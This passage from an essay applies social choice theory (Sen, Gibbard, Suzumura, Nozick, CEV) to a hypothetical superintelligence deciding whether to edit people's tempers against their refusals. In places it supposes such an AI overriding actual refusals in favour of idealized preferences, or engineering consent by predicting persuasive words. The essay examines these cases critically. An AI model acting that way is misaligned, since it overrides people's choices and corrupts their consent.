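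Recent surveys and frameworks pay more attention to unanimity than to rights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines how training on human comparisons settles disagreements. When the data are complete and each output can be scored separately without restriction, the standard method ranks outputs by their *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the output to a randomly chosen alternative. Under Ann's and Ben's original rankings, with each of the other three states equally likely as the alternative, "both edited" scores 4/6, the two states in which only one person is edited score 3/6 each, and "neither" scores 2/6. The method would therefore choose "both edited" over "neither", following the unanimous preference and overriding both refusals.

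In practice, a model uses the same parameters to score every output, so it cannot set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that training can then give an output a higher score than one that everyone prefers to it. The parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others well may mean getting the unanimous one wrong. So real systems may violate the Pareto principle without protecting anyone's rights in return. The survey uses people's judgments as given and does not consider idealized preferences or personal spheres.

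Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a whole AI system as a rule that turns the stated preferences of those it affects into an outcome. They propose to evaluate such systems by how often they violate principles such as unanimity and Pareto efficiency. The principles they discuss for this purpose do not include personal rights. Their measure would count a violation if a system honoured both Ann's and Ben's refusals, because both prefer another outcome. An evaluator would need a separate measure to detect when a system overrides a refusal to reach that outcome.

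*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for many AI systems, each following standards that the people concerned have negotiated for its role. It rejects the aim of aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. The negotiated standards could include a right to refuse edits. But if idealized people did the negotiating, Ann might find that her idealized self had agreed to a standard without that right.

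*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) considers a setting closer to a world with a superintelligence. It cites Sen's work as the background for "autonomy rights", and assumes people have preferences about these rights as well as about goods. An outcome is then efficient if no one can be made better off, counting both goods and rights, without making someone else worse off. This protects Ann's right to refuse to the extent that she values having it, but she could still lose it if everyone, including her, preferred another combination of goods and rights.

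Perrier also considers AI agents that have several sets of preferences and switch between them with context. To say what is good for such an agent, an institution needs a "welfare selector", a rule for which set counts in each context. Ann's actual and idealized preferences pose a similar problem for a superintelligence. In the mixed case, the superintelligence uses both sets for a single decision about her temper, one to show that everyone agrees and the other to show that she refuses.

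## The view that unanimity should give way

Prude and Lewd would both rather Prude read the book than Lewd read it, but only because of what each man wants for the other. Sen thought that a shared preference with this origin should not override each man's choice about his own reading. He objected to applying the Pareto principle mechanically, without asking why people prefer what they do, but he did not reject unanimity in general. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) quotes Sen's 1976 remark that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

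Sen had a more general reason for thinking that unanimity should give way. Suppose that in one state, the government has taxed a rich man and given the money to a poor man. In another, it has instead let the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Sen stipulates that each man is exactly as well off in both states, so anyone who judges states only by how well off people are must call them equally good. To explain what is wrong with the torture, one has to consider where the poor man's satisfaction comes from. The Pareto principle leaves out the same information whenever everyone ranks two states the same way.

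Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, apply this reasoning to a man who does not want to read a book, and wants even more strongly that a certain woman should not read it. The greater strength of the second desire does not alone make it morally more important, because he has a right to decide about his own reading and not about hers. Prude is in the same position. He would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it, but only because his wish about Lewd is stronger than his wish about himself. If the strength of that wish does not give it authority over Lewd, it is unclear why it should gain authority when Lewd has a similar wish about Prude.

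Chang replies that it would be objectionable if other people's wishes about Prude outweighed Prude's own, but here Prude does the weighing, and by his own values his wish about Lewd takes priority. Overruling him looks like protecting him from his own preferences. Sen's remedy partly answers this objection, because it lets people decide which of their own preferences society should count.

### Counting only part of a ranking

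Sen proposed the remedy in 1976, and Suzumura formalized it in 1978. It separates a person's whole ranking from the part she wants counted. Ann might dislike Ben's pink walls but not want her dislike to affect what colour he may have.

The *conditional Pareto principle* applies only to counted preferences. In Suzumura's version, the rule must not choose y when x is available, everyone counts x as at least as good as y, and at least one person does not count y as at least as good as x. Sen's contradiction returns if people want their whole rankings counted. If they want nothing counted, the principle never applies, so the contradiction disappears but unanimous preferences no longer constrain the choice. Sen needed a reasonable restriction between these extremes.

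His solution relies on people who are *liberal* in the sense that they want their preferences to count only where these fit everyone's choices in their own spheres. A liberal person first collects what each person prefers within that person's own sphere. She then looks for a *compatible ranking*, a complete ranking of the states that agrees with all of these protected preferences. At least one exists if the rights are coherent, meaning that they contain no critical loop. Finally, she compares the compatible ranking with her own and counts only the preferences that appear in both. She never gives up a protected preference of her own, because the compatible ranking includes it.

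This takes a lot of information about other people's rights and wishes, so Suzumura allows for a "passive" liberal, who knows only her own ranking and that she wants to be liberal. A well-informed umpire works out which of her preferences to count. No human umpire could do this for billions of people, but a superintelligence that could already predict their idealized wishes might be able to.

### Why one liberal person is enough

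Suzumura proves that if the rights are coherent and at least one person is liberal, some rule works for every profile, honours everyone's rights and obeys the conditional Pareto principle. He credits the theorem to Sen.

One liberal person is enough because the conditional Pareto principle applies only when everyone's counted preferences agree, and she counts no preference that conflicts with her compatible ranking. Every unanimous preference that the principle enforces therefore agrees with that ranking, as do everyone's protected preferences. Because the ranking has no cycles, some state can always be chosen. With one liberal person, Suzumura's rule chooses the highest available state in her compatible ranking and uses unanimous counted preferences to break ties.

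Prude's and Lewd's rights are compatible with only one ranking, which puts Lewd reading the book above no one reading it, and Prude reading it below both. If Prude is liberal, he still counts his preference for no one reading the book over reading it himself, but not his preferences for either of these outcomes over Lewd reading it. The preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading is then no longer unanimous, so the rule gives the book to Lewd. The result is the same if Lewd is liberal instead. Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, points out that a liberal third person would have the same effect, since unanimity requires that person's support too.

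In other cases, the outcome depends on who is liberal and which compatible ranking that person uses. In the earlier four-state example, the rights require only that x be above y and z above w, and thirteen rankings are compatible with them. If the first person is liberal and uses the ranking x, y, z, w, the rule chooses x. If the second is liberal and uses z, w, x, y, it chooses z. Yet both people prefer w to x and y to z. A superintelligence that acted as umpire for passive liberals could therefore decide the outcome by choosing among the compatible rankings, while still respecting everybody's rights.

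### Ann as a liberal

The theorem covers opt-out rights, because Suzumura's remedy also works when rights run in only one direction. With the original payoffs, Ann and Ben would each refuse the edit whatever the other did. Every compatible ranking must then put "neither edited" first, the two states in which only one person is edited next, and "both edited" last. If Ann is liberal, she treats her six preferences as follows.

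| Ann's preference | Does she count it? |
|---|---|
| "Only Ben edited" over "both edited" | Yes, this is her own refusal |
| "Neither" over "only Ann edited" | Yes, this is her own refusal |
| "Only Ben edited" over "neither" | No, Ben would refuse |
| "Both edited" over "only Ann edited" | No, Ben would refuse |
| "Both edited" over "neither" | No, the refusals together imply the opposite |
| "Only Ben edited" over "only Ann edited" | Only if her compatible ranking agrees |

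Ann still prefers "both edited" to "neither" but does not want this preference to override anyone's refusal. Ben may want his whole ranking counted, but he can no longer produce unanimity on his own, so "neither" can stand. The umpire has no real discretion here, because every compatible ranking has the same first choice.

This theorem would not apply if Ann and Ben had full control over their own tempers, because those rights contain a critical loop. But Suzumura proves a similar theorem for Gibbard's rights over unconditional preferences, and one person who respects those preferences is again enough. In Gibbard's example, each man then gets the colour he wants for his own bedroom walls, although both would have preferred to exchange colours. Suzumura and Suga (1986), in *Gibbardian libertarian claims revisited*, extend the result to a system in which people sometimes waive their rights,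 and show that one "socially unconcerned" person would also be enough.

The remedy can cause large losses. Ann may accept losing 2 under "neither" because of her liberal convictions, but Ben loses as much and has not agreed to it. In the society of 1,001 people, one liberal person could impose the same loss on everyone, even if the other thousand wanted their preference for the edits counted. This is a lot of power for one person, although any principle that requires unanimity gives the same power to anyone who dissents.

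Suzumura also shows how rights could give way if the rule may compare different people's welfare. A person then loses her say over two states if the worst-off person in the state she objects to is at least as well off as the worst-off person in the other. Suppose Ann's and Ben's payoffs measure their welfare on a common scale. Ann may not insist on "only Ben edited" over "both edited", because the worst-off person would get 0 instead of 3. Ben loses the corresponding right. Each of them may still refuse to be the only one edited, and both prefer "both edited" to "neither", so the rule chooses "both edited". Adding information can therefore preserve either the refusals or the unanimous preference, depending on what the information is about.

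### What people would leave out of their own volitions

CEV already includes a filter that resembles Sen's. Like Sen, Yudkowsky distinguishes what a person wants from what she wants counted. He says her volition should include only the desires that she would want it to include. The superintelligence would remove the others before it worked out what her volition favours and combined it with other people's.

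Suppose that on reflection, Ann and Ben would each prefer to leave out their wish about the other's temper. That removes the 3s from their payoffs and leaves only the 1 that each gains from keeping their own temper. Both then like "neither" best, so they no longer share a wish for the edits that the superintelligence could act on. Yudkowsky's clause has the same effect here as Sen's filter.

But the clause lets people endorse any desire, including a meddlesome one. Ben has to live next door to Ann, and he may decide after long reflection that his wish for a calmer neighbour is reasonable. The conflict would then remain. If Ben were a liberal in Sen's sense, he could still think his wish reasonable, but he would not want it counted against Ann's refusal.

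The clause can also remove the preference that an opt-out right is meant to protect. Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, and Ann might likewise hope to outgrow her fondness for her temper. If she and Ben both wanted that fondness left out but kept their wishes about each other, "both edited" would give each of them 3 and "neither" would give them 0. Nothing in their volitions would then count against the edits. Sen's liberal, by contrast, never drops a preference that her own right protects.

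One liberal person can block a unanimous preference, but Yudkowsky does not require unanimity. If one of the 1,001 people wanted her wish for calmer neighbours left out, the other thousand wishes could still be strong and clear enough for the superintelligence to act on. The clause would protect Ann only if many others also wanted their wishes left out.

### Laundered and external preferences

Designers who did not want to depend on people's own liberalism could remove certain preferences themselves. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, agrees that some preferences, such as a sadist's, deserve no respect, but recommends that we "launder" people's preferences before we give up on using them and turn to rights. Chang quotes him describing this as a system of "input filters", which exclude whole classes of preferences before anyone adds up the rest. The modified CEV on the AI Alignment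 Forum, which disregards certain preferences about other people, would also use an input filter.

In his chapter of the volume edited by Sen and Williams, the economist John Harsanyi combined such a filter with something close to idealized preferences. He distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her "true" ones, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He wanted society to follow true preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

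Harsanyi therefore did not rely on information and reflection to remove every objectionable preference. But his filter would not settle Ann and Ben's case. Their wish for fewer feuds is neither sadistic nor malicious, so the filter would leave the 3s in place and the conflict would remain.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion, counting only *personal* preferences and not *external* ones. As Chang explains, a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about which goods or opportunities other people should have. A white applicant might support a law school's exclusion of Black students because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one.

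Whether this helps Ann depends on why Ben wants her to be calmer. If he thinks anger is beneath human dignity, his preference is external and the filter removes it. If he wants quiet evenings, his preference seems personal, and the filter keeps it. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good", and that a broad enough definition would turn every external preference into a personal one. Sen's filter avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on motives. A liberal Ben would set aside either preference if Ann refused.

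Dworkin defended excluding external preferences by arguing that including them amounts to double counting. They make a person's prospects depend on how much others like her or approve of her way of life, as well as on what those others want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's argument is circular, since counting an external preference is double counting only if it should not have counted at all. He thinks a better reason for exclusion is the principle of equal concern for everyone, which many external preferences conflict with. That principle explains why society might ignore racist preferences, but it doesn't explain why society should ignore Ben's preference that Ann be calmer, since he can want that without thinking any less of her.

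Giving external preferences less weight would not be enough for a superintelligence that adds up payoffs. In the society of 1,001 people, Ann's edit lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3 in total. If the superintelligence gave their gains a tenth of the weight, the total would fall to 0.3 and her loss would outweigh it. But with 10,000 neighbours, the weighted total would be 3 again. Chang similarly argues that however little weight each persecutor's satisfaction receives, the satisfaction of a large enough majority could outweigh the victims' suffering.

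### Concern for others

A filter that removes every preference about other people also removes kind ones. Dworkin's category of external preferences includes those of a white man who is glad when Black people succeed but gladder when other whites do. Chang accepts that society should ignore this kind of partial sympathy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore all concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious.

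Dworkin would even exclude some preferences about a person's own life, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who excluded such preferences would see no value in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would let people's moral views shape what they want for themselves, but would not count those views as reasons to control others.

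Suppose Ann is fond of her temper but willing to accept the edit for Ben's sake. A filter that excluded her concern for Ben would count only her fondness, and so leave her temper unchanged against her own considered choice. Sen's filter does not exclude her willingness merely because it is for Ben's sake, and it does not automatically exclude Ben's concern for Ann either. If he wants her to be calmer for her health and she agrees, his preference fits her choice. But a liberal Ben has to set that preference aside if she refuses, even if he is right about her health.

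### If nobody is liberal

If everyone wants their whole ranking counted, nobody is a liberal in Sen's sense, and no umpire can help. The designers could still impose Sen's filter, but they would then be deciding which of Ann's preferences to ignore against her wishes, and Chang's charge of paternalism would fully apply to them.

Craven doubts that rights can last under these conditions. He treats liberalism as a relation between people's preferences and gives nobody a right that the rule must enforce. Ben is liberal toward Ann over a private matter if he adopts whatever preference she has. Under majority voting, she gets her way if at least half of society is liberal toward her. Under a dictatorship, only the dictator needs to be. Craven concludes that people keep their rights only while enough others want them to. This seems plausible as a description of politics, but the designers of a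 superintelligence might be able to build in a right that did not depend on continuing support. They would then have to let it override unanimous preferences, even when nobody wanted it to.

Chang also doubts that liberal people create an exception to the Pareto principle. If Ann does not want her preference for "both edited" to count, perhaps she does not prefer it, all things considered. In that case the preference is not unanimous, and choosing "neither" does not violate the principle. Sen replied that a preference can mean what a person desires or what she would choose. Ann might be happier with both of them edited and still decline to bring that about, because she thinks people should mind their own business. Chang accepts the distinction but sees no reason to impose a benefit on Ann that she would rather forgo.

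If Ann is liberal, the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the same outcome. It matters more if she and Ben are not liberal and would both gladly give up their refusals. Chang would then follow their shared preference and let them trade their rights, whereas Sen denied that unanimity must always prevail. Some economists argue that it must, because otherwise society will sometimes make everyone worse off.

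### When the actual Ann refuses

In the mixed case, Sen's filter helps only if idealized people respect actual people's choices. Suppose again that idealized Ann and Ben would welcome both edits, but the actual Ann refuses hers. If a liberal idealized Ben considers only what idealized Ann wants for herself, he sets aside none of his preferences and the contradiction remains. If he respects the actual Ann's refusal, he does not count his preference for "both edited", and her refusal can stand. Suzumura's proof still works with this change, because it needs only coherent refusals and one person whose counted preferences fit them.

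Idealized Ann could also set her preference aside, but that is a greater demand than Suzumura makes of a liberal. She would have to leave a preference about her own temper uncounted, out of respect for an earlier self she thinks is mistaken. If Ann were the only person in the world, nobody else could do this for her. Yudkowsky's clause lets people leave out any desire, so it would allow Ann to do this but would not require it.

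Laundering doesn't solve the mixed case either. If a filter removed the 3s, idealized Ann and Ben would each still gain 1 from their own edit, so both would prefer "both edited" to "neither". If the actual Ann and Ben both refused, their refusals would put "neither" above "only Ben edited", and "only Ben edited" above "both edited". Society's preferences would again form a circle, even though everyone would care only about their own temper and the filter would have no external or malicious preferences left to remove. Harsanyi would follow the true preferences and edit them both, unless those preferences included a strong enough wish to have their refusals respected.

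## The view that people should be able to waive their rights

With their original payoffs, Ann and Ben each get 1 if both refuse the edit that removes their tempers and 3 if both accept it. Suppose they go to the superintelligence together and each offers to accept the edit if the other does. If Ann can't waive her right to refuse, the superintelligence has to turn them away. This leaves her worse off by her own judgment, not just in the opinion of a neighbour or a wiser self. The right was meant to give her control over her temper, but she would have more control if she could waive it.

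Sen protected rights by limiting the weak Pareto principle. In 1974, Gibbard instead kept the principle intact and limited the rights. Suzumura reports that Gibbard appealed to the libertarian idea of free contract, under which people may exercise their rights or trade them for something they want more.

### When a right counts as waived

Suppose Ann has a right to put state x above state y, and she prefers x. Under Gibbard's rule, whether her right stands depends on what could happen after she uses it. From x, the others can move society to any available state that everyone prefers to x, or to one that some other person prefers and has a right to insist on. They can then make further moves of the same kind from each new state. If some series of moves ends in a state other than y that Ann likes no better than y, her right over x and y counts as waived, because the others could take away whatever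 she gained. Otherwise, her right stands and the rule must not choose y.

| Right | What the others could do next | Does the right stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Prude refuses to read the book | Lewd insists on reading it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself | No |
| Lewd reads the book when otherwise no one would | Both prefer that Prude reads it, and Prude then refuses, which only leads back to no one reading | Yes |
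| Ann refuses when Ben has accepted | Ben refuses too, so Ann gets 1 instead of 3 | No |
| Ann refuses when Ben has refused | Both prefer that both accept, and Ben then refuses, which only leads back to Ann alone being edited | Yes |

If Prude waives his right, the only remaining outcome is that he reads the book, because Lewd's right rules out no one reading it and unanimity rules out Lewd reading it. In the example of Ann and Ben, Ben's rights mirror Ann's. Neither of them can be the only one edited, and unanimity rules out editing neither, so the superintelligence edits both.

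Ann loses her right to refuse only because Ben has the same right and could respond to her refusal with his own. If Ben had no such right, Ann's refusal would stand, and the superintelligence would edit only Ben.

Gibbard proved that this rule works for every profile and never conflicts with the weak Pareto principle. To see why, suppose that unanimous preferences and the rights still standing formed a cycle, and follow it from each state to the better one. Whenever Ann uses a right to leave a state, she must prefer every state that the others can bring about before she next acts to the one she left, or her right would have lapsed. So each state she leaves by right is better for her than the last one she left. These states cannot keep getting better for her around a cycle, so she acts only once, and the state she leaves is the one she likes least in the cycle.

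No unanimous preference could have led to that state, because Ann would not have shared it. Somebody else's right must have led there, and the same reasoning applies to that person and to each person before them in the cycle. The cycle would then consist entirely of rights, each used once by a different person to change something in their own life. But society cannot return to where it started if nobody reverses their change.

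The rule protects much less in the society of 1,001 people, where each neighbour's edit is worth only 0.003 to Ann. If everyone has accepted, her refusal lapses because 334 others could refuse after her, however unlikely that is, and leave her with 2.998 instead of 3.

The rule also allows the superintelligence to edit 667 people and spare the other 334. Those it edits get 1.998 each and the rest get 3.001. No alternative is better for everyone, since the 334 have more than the 3 they would get if everyone were edited. None of the 667 can refuse, because each would get only 1 if everyone refused. A rule meant to spare people from rights that hurt them can therefore leave most of them with less than they would get if everyone were edited, while a minority gets slightly more.

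### Repairs and false threats

The economist Jerry Kelly thought that people lost their rights too easily under Gibbard's rule. If the worst that can happen to Ann is a state just as good for her as y, she loses nothing by using her right, so Kelly let a right lapse only if the others could leave its holder strictly worse off. In a further revision, Ann would also keep her right if she could repair the damage with her own later moves, unless the others could then undo the repair.

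In a 1980 paper on the voluntary exchange of rights, Suzumura proved that no rule that works for every profile can meet either revised condition, even if it ignores unanimity. This refuted Kelly's belief that the changes left Gibbard's results essentially intact.

His counterexample is a variant of Gibbard's contradiction over bedroom walls, in which Ann dislikes both mismatches equally and Ben dislikes both matches equally. Whenever Ann repaints to match, Ben can repaint too, leaving her with the other mismatch. Her right lapses under Gibbard's rule because she has gained nothing, but it stands under Kelly's because she has lost nothing. Ben's rights stand under Kelly's rule for the same reason, and together their rights exclude every combination of colours.

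Suzumura defended Gibbard's treatment of ties on the practical grounds that using a right well requires a great deal of information about everyone else, so using it for no gain would be unwise. That defence weakens if a superintelligence can give people the information without any effort on their part. Adding Kelly's allowance for repairs brings the contradiction back, even with Gibbard's treatment of ties. Suzumura also tried protecting only people whose preferences about their own affairs are unconditional. With three or more people, this version conflicts even with a very mild form of unanimity, under which a rule that chooses one state must also choose any available state that everyone prefers to it.

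None of these repairs would change the result for Ann and Ben, whose refusals lapse under every version. A weakness that matters more to them is that the rule rewards false threats. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni 1976) shows this with an example of Gibbard's. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin's right to stay single stands. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's refusal seems to lead to her marrying the judge, so his right lapses and he has to marry her.

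Ben could do the same to Ann. Suppose he would secretly be glad to be rid of his temper, and gains 1 from his own edit as well as 3 from hers. If he admits this, nobody believes he would refuse his edit in response to her refusing hers, so her refusal stands and he gets 1. If he claims to love his temper, her refusal lapses, both edits go ahead, and he gets 4.

A superintelligence that could read Ben's real preferences would catch the lie, which is an advantage over any human court. But Ben might then try to become fond of his temper so that his threat would be sincere. Karni adds that the outcome depends on which states are available. If marrying the judge is not an option, Angelina has no threat to make and Edwin stays single, even though nobody marries the judge in either case.

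### Trading rights

Gibbard's rule uses people's rankings to determine when a right is of no use to them, without any deal between them. In 1987, Harel and Nitzan proposed that people should exchange the rights themselves. Prude cares more about keeping the book from Lewd than about avoiding it himself, in the sense that the first preference spans his whole ranking and the second only part of it. In the same sense, Lewd cares more about Prude's reading the book than about reading it himself. So they exchange rights, and Prude now decides whether Lewd or no one reads the book, while Lewd decides whether Prude or no one does. Prude rules out the outcome in which Lewd reads it, Lewd rules out the outcome in which no one does, and so Prude reads it.

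Suzumura objects that this is paternalism rather than liberalism, since Prude now decides what Lewd may read according to Prude's own tastes. A supporter of trade can reply that a paternalist overrides people, whereas Lewd agreed to the exchange and got what he wanted. I think this reply is fair, but it supports giving up a right more clearly than transferring it to someone else.

If Ann and Ben exchanged their opt-out rights, Ann would hold the right to refuse Ben's edit, which she would never use, and Ben would hold the right to refuse hers. The superintelligence could then edit only Ann, which is worth 0 to her and 4 to Ben. Ann avoids this risk if she instead offers to accept her edit only if Ben accepts his.

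Suzumura also found a technical fault in Harel and Nitzan's scheme, which lets people exchange single states from the pairs they control and so creates new pairs. In his example, one person decides between x and y and between v and z, while the other decides between v and x and between w and z. These rights contain no critical loop. If the first person trades y for the second person's z, the first now also decides between x and z, and the pairs x and z, z and v, and v and x form a critical loop. Suzumura sees no sense in trading a state separately from the choice it belongs to. A scheme that let people trade only whole rights would avoid this fault.

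### Keeping the bargain

A bargain over private life is easy to break and unpleasant to enforce. After promising to read the book, Prude would still rather not read it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, has Lewd break the deal by picking up a copy the following week. To enforce the deal, the state would have to make him pay Prude a penalty, imprison him if he refused, and as a last resort kill him if he resisted. It would also have to find out what he reads at home. Even someone who thinks the two men should be free to make the deal may not want the state to enforce it.

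A reliable enforcer removes some of this ugliness. In an essay published by Liberty Fund (2015), Zed is a large, loyal dog that bites anyone who breaks a valid contract and cannot be bribed with treats. If Zed is well trained, people keep their contracts and he never bites. A superintelligence could enforce contracts in the same way. But deterrence only works if the enforcer can detect a breach, so it would have to watch Prude and Lewd even if neither ever cheated.

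Ann and Ben's bargain can be enforced without observation. Each would gain 1 by backing out after the other's edit, but the superintelligence can wait until both have agreed and then edit them at the same moment. Ann also cannot use her opt-out right to back out later, since restoring her old temper would be a new intervention. The enforcement objection is therefore much weaker for edits than for reading. However, Ann may be unable to withdraw her consent once the superintelligence has acted on it.

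People might reach such bargains if each can predict how the other will respond. Suzumura examined this case using Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which people choose policies for responding to one another instead of single actions. In a prisoner's dilemma with Ann's and Ben's rankings, two outcomes are then stable, "both edited" and "neither". Only the first is efficient, and Suzumura takes this as a way out of Sen's conflict. But prediction alone does not determine which stable outcome they reach, so Ann and Ben still have to settle on the efficient one. In the dispute over bedroom walls, no outcome is stable in this sense.

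Two people should be able to agree on it easily, since each can offer to accept the edit if the other does, and neither loses anything by offering. Agreement is harder in larger groups. Perrier cites economic research suggesting that AI could make it cheaper to find out what people want and to enforce their contracts, without guaranteeing that they end up better off. The example of the 1,001 people shows how they can fail to end up better off even if every contract is free to write and impossible to break.

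If all 1,001 people sign a contract to be edited, each gets 3, but any one of them can stop it by refusing. A smaller group can still go ahead. If 335 people agree to be edited together, each of them gets 1.002, slightly more than the 1 they had, and everyone else gets 2.005. Another 335 can then gain by making the same agreement, which raises all 670 to 2.007. The remaining 331 now have 3.01 each and no reason to sign anything. Everyone would like to be among those 331, so everyone has a reason to let others sign first, and if they all wait, nobody is edited.

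### Whose waiver counts

So far, the same version of Ann has both held the rights and waived them. In the mixed case, the superintelligence has to determine whether the actual or the idealized Ann can waive her right.

Suppose the superintelligence infers Ann's waiver from her idealized preferences. On reflection, she and Ben would each welcome their own edit, so idealized Ann has no use for a right to refuse and would waive it. If the actual Ann refuses the edit, the superintelligence replies that she has already agreed. She then loses her right exactly when her idealized self disagrees with her, and in the mixed case that is the only time she needs it against the aggregate.

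Gibbard's rule infers the waiver from Ann's actual preferences, which is less drastic but may still misjudge what she wants. Her payoffs describe what she wants for the two tempers, but she may also want to make the decision herself. If she understands that Ben will refuse in return and still says no, treating her right as waived replaces her decision with a calculation about her interests.

The rule also doesn't always help in the mixed case. Suppose Ben has permanently accepted his edit, so only the edit to Ann's temper is undecided. If she refuses, the others can only follow the idealized unanimous preference back to "both edited". That is the state she has just left, so returning to it does not count as making her worse off, and her right stands. Her right rules out "both edited" and unanimity still rules out "only Ben edited", so the superintelligence again has nothing left to choose.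 Gibbard's proof fails here because it assumes that Ann shares every unanimous preference, and the actual Ann does not share this one.

The remaining option is to count only a waiver that the actual Ann gives. This keeps her protection but cannot guarantee that the Pareto principle is satisfied. She may refuse to waive her right because she distrusts the superintelligence, hopes that others will accept first, or likes her temper. If enough people refuse, the calmer society that everyone would favour on reflection does not come about. A defender of waivers can accept this result more easily than a defender of unanimity can. The objection to an unwaivable right was that it trapped Ann in an outcome she wanted to leave, and that objection does not apply if she stays by choice.

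Even explicit agreement may not be enough to make a waiver valid. Economists often hold that the government should not stop a contract that adults make voluntarily and that harms nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, points out that this principle is ill-defined until we know what counts as voluntary. Ben's offer to accept if Ann does is an ordinary offer, but it is less clear whether Ann signs voluntarily if the superintelligence has predicted which words will make her sign, and uses them. The superintelligence's power to arrange and enforce bargains resolves several of the older objections to waivers, but it also makes Ann's consent harder to trust.

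### Rights that are not for sale

If people can waive any right, they can give up very important ones. *Inalienable rights and contracts* (2012) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." Few philosophers agree, and liberal democracies do not follow this view. *Classical Liberalism and the Abolition of Certain Voluntary Contracts* lists contracts that these democracies no longer recognise, including voluntary slavery and coverture, under which a wife lost her separate legal identity.

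Accepting one edit is very different from slavery, because Ann keeps her right to refuse the next one. A contract that waived her right to refuse any future edit would be much closer to slavery. Designers could let people waive the right case by case without recognising a general waiver.

Two papers from 2026 build untradeable rights into welfare economics. Under the first welfare theorem, competition leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome if certain conditions hold, including complete markets. Perrier's version for economies with advanced AI requires every right that affects people's welfare to be priced, assigned to someone or protected by institutions. People can trade priced rights, but Perrier holds assigned and protected rights fixed when comparing outcomes, so an improvement that requires changing them does not count against the market's efficiency.

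If editing Ann and Ben meant changing a protected right, "both edited" would drop out of the comparison, and "neither" could count as efficient even though both of them prefer the excluded outcome. Narrowing efficiency in this way makes the theorem compatible with their rights, but it doesn't give either of them the missing 2.

According to the second welfare theorem, under further conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome once the government has redistributed wealth. Perrier introduces *non-fungible* autonomy rights. A right is non-fungible for Ann if no amount of goods, given or taken away, would leave her indifferent to a change in it. Perrier proves that if an efficient outcome depends on such a right and no institution secures it, prices and transfers alone cannot produce that outcome. The theorem also requires that nobody can manipulate another person's preferences between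 the transfers and the trading, and that institutions can verify what people actually received. Both conditions would matter for a superintelligence that arranged waivers.

Whether a right is non-fungible in this sense depends on its holder's preferences. If nothing could make up for losing her right to refuse, Ann would not trade it, and a ban on trading it would not make her worse off. With the original payoffs, she would give up her right in return for Ben giving up his, and gain 2. Preventing that trade would require the other kind of protection, which applies whatever she wants, and both she and Ben would stay at 1.

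## The view that rights are permitted actions, not guaranteed outcomes

So far, this report has treated Ann's right over her temper as a power to put one social state above another in society's ranking. Nozick thought that this way of describing rights caused the paradox. In a 1974 passage that *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009) quotes at length, he wrote that the exercise of people's rights "fixes some features of the world", and that society may then rank the remaining possibilities. If Nozick chooses to live in Massachusetts, his choice rules out the social states in which he lives in New York before society ranks the rest.

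Nozick called rights of this kind *side constraints*. A side constraint limits what others may do in pursuit of their goals, and is not itself a goal. A superintelligence whose goal was to see refusals respected might override Ann's refusal so that two other people's would be respected. If her refusal is a side constraint, the superintelligence may not override it, even for that purpose.

*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes a similar idea from Farrell. He thought that if two states differ only in a matter private to one person, society has no choice to make between them. He would put such states in one group, let society choose among the groups, and leave the choice within a group to the people concerned. In Ann and Ben's case, "neither edited" differs from "only Ann edited" only in Ann's temper, and "only Ann edited" differs from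 "both edited" only in Ben's, so all four states belong to one group. Society therefore has nothing to decide, even though Ann and Ben both prefer "both edited" to "neither edited". Farrell admitted that people would fight over how large the groups should be.

### Rights as game forms

Game theory offers a way to make Nozick's idea exact. A *game form* consists of a set of players, a list of actions open to each, a set of possible outcomes, and a rule that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions. It contains no preferences. Once we add the players' preferences, it becomes a game. Ann and Ben's game form looks like this:

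| | Ben accepts | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts | Both edited | Only Ann edited |
| Ann refuses | Only Ben edited | Neither edited |

In 1981, Peter Gärdenfors described rights by the outcomes that a person or group can guarantee, and in 1985 Robert Sugden used game forms directly. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the approach in 1992. On their account, a right consists of actions that its holder may freely choose, actions that other people may not take, or both. If a neighbour invites Ann to a party, she may go or stay at home, and nobody may harass her for her choice. If she is not invited, she may not force her way in. Her right lets her choose whether to accept an invitation, but it does not guarantee that she will enjoy the party.

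Some rights give their holder nothing to choose. Gaertner and his co-authors imagine a Hindu who wants the government to execute him for his religion so that he can become a martyr. Executing him would still violate his right not to be persecuted. A description of rights in terms of what people prefer misses this violation. Similarly, a rule that forbids editing Ann until she accepts still applies when a superintelligence discovers that she would like the result.

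### Choosing without knowing what others will do

The 1992 paper tests Sen's account on two men who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match and the non-conformist wants them to differ.

| | Conformist's ranking | Non-conformist's ranking |
|---|---|---|
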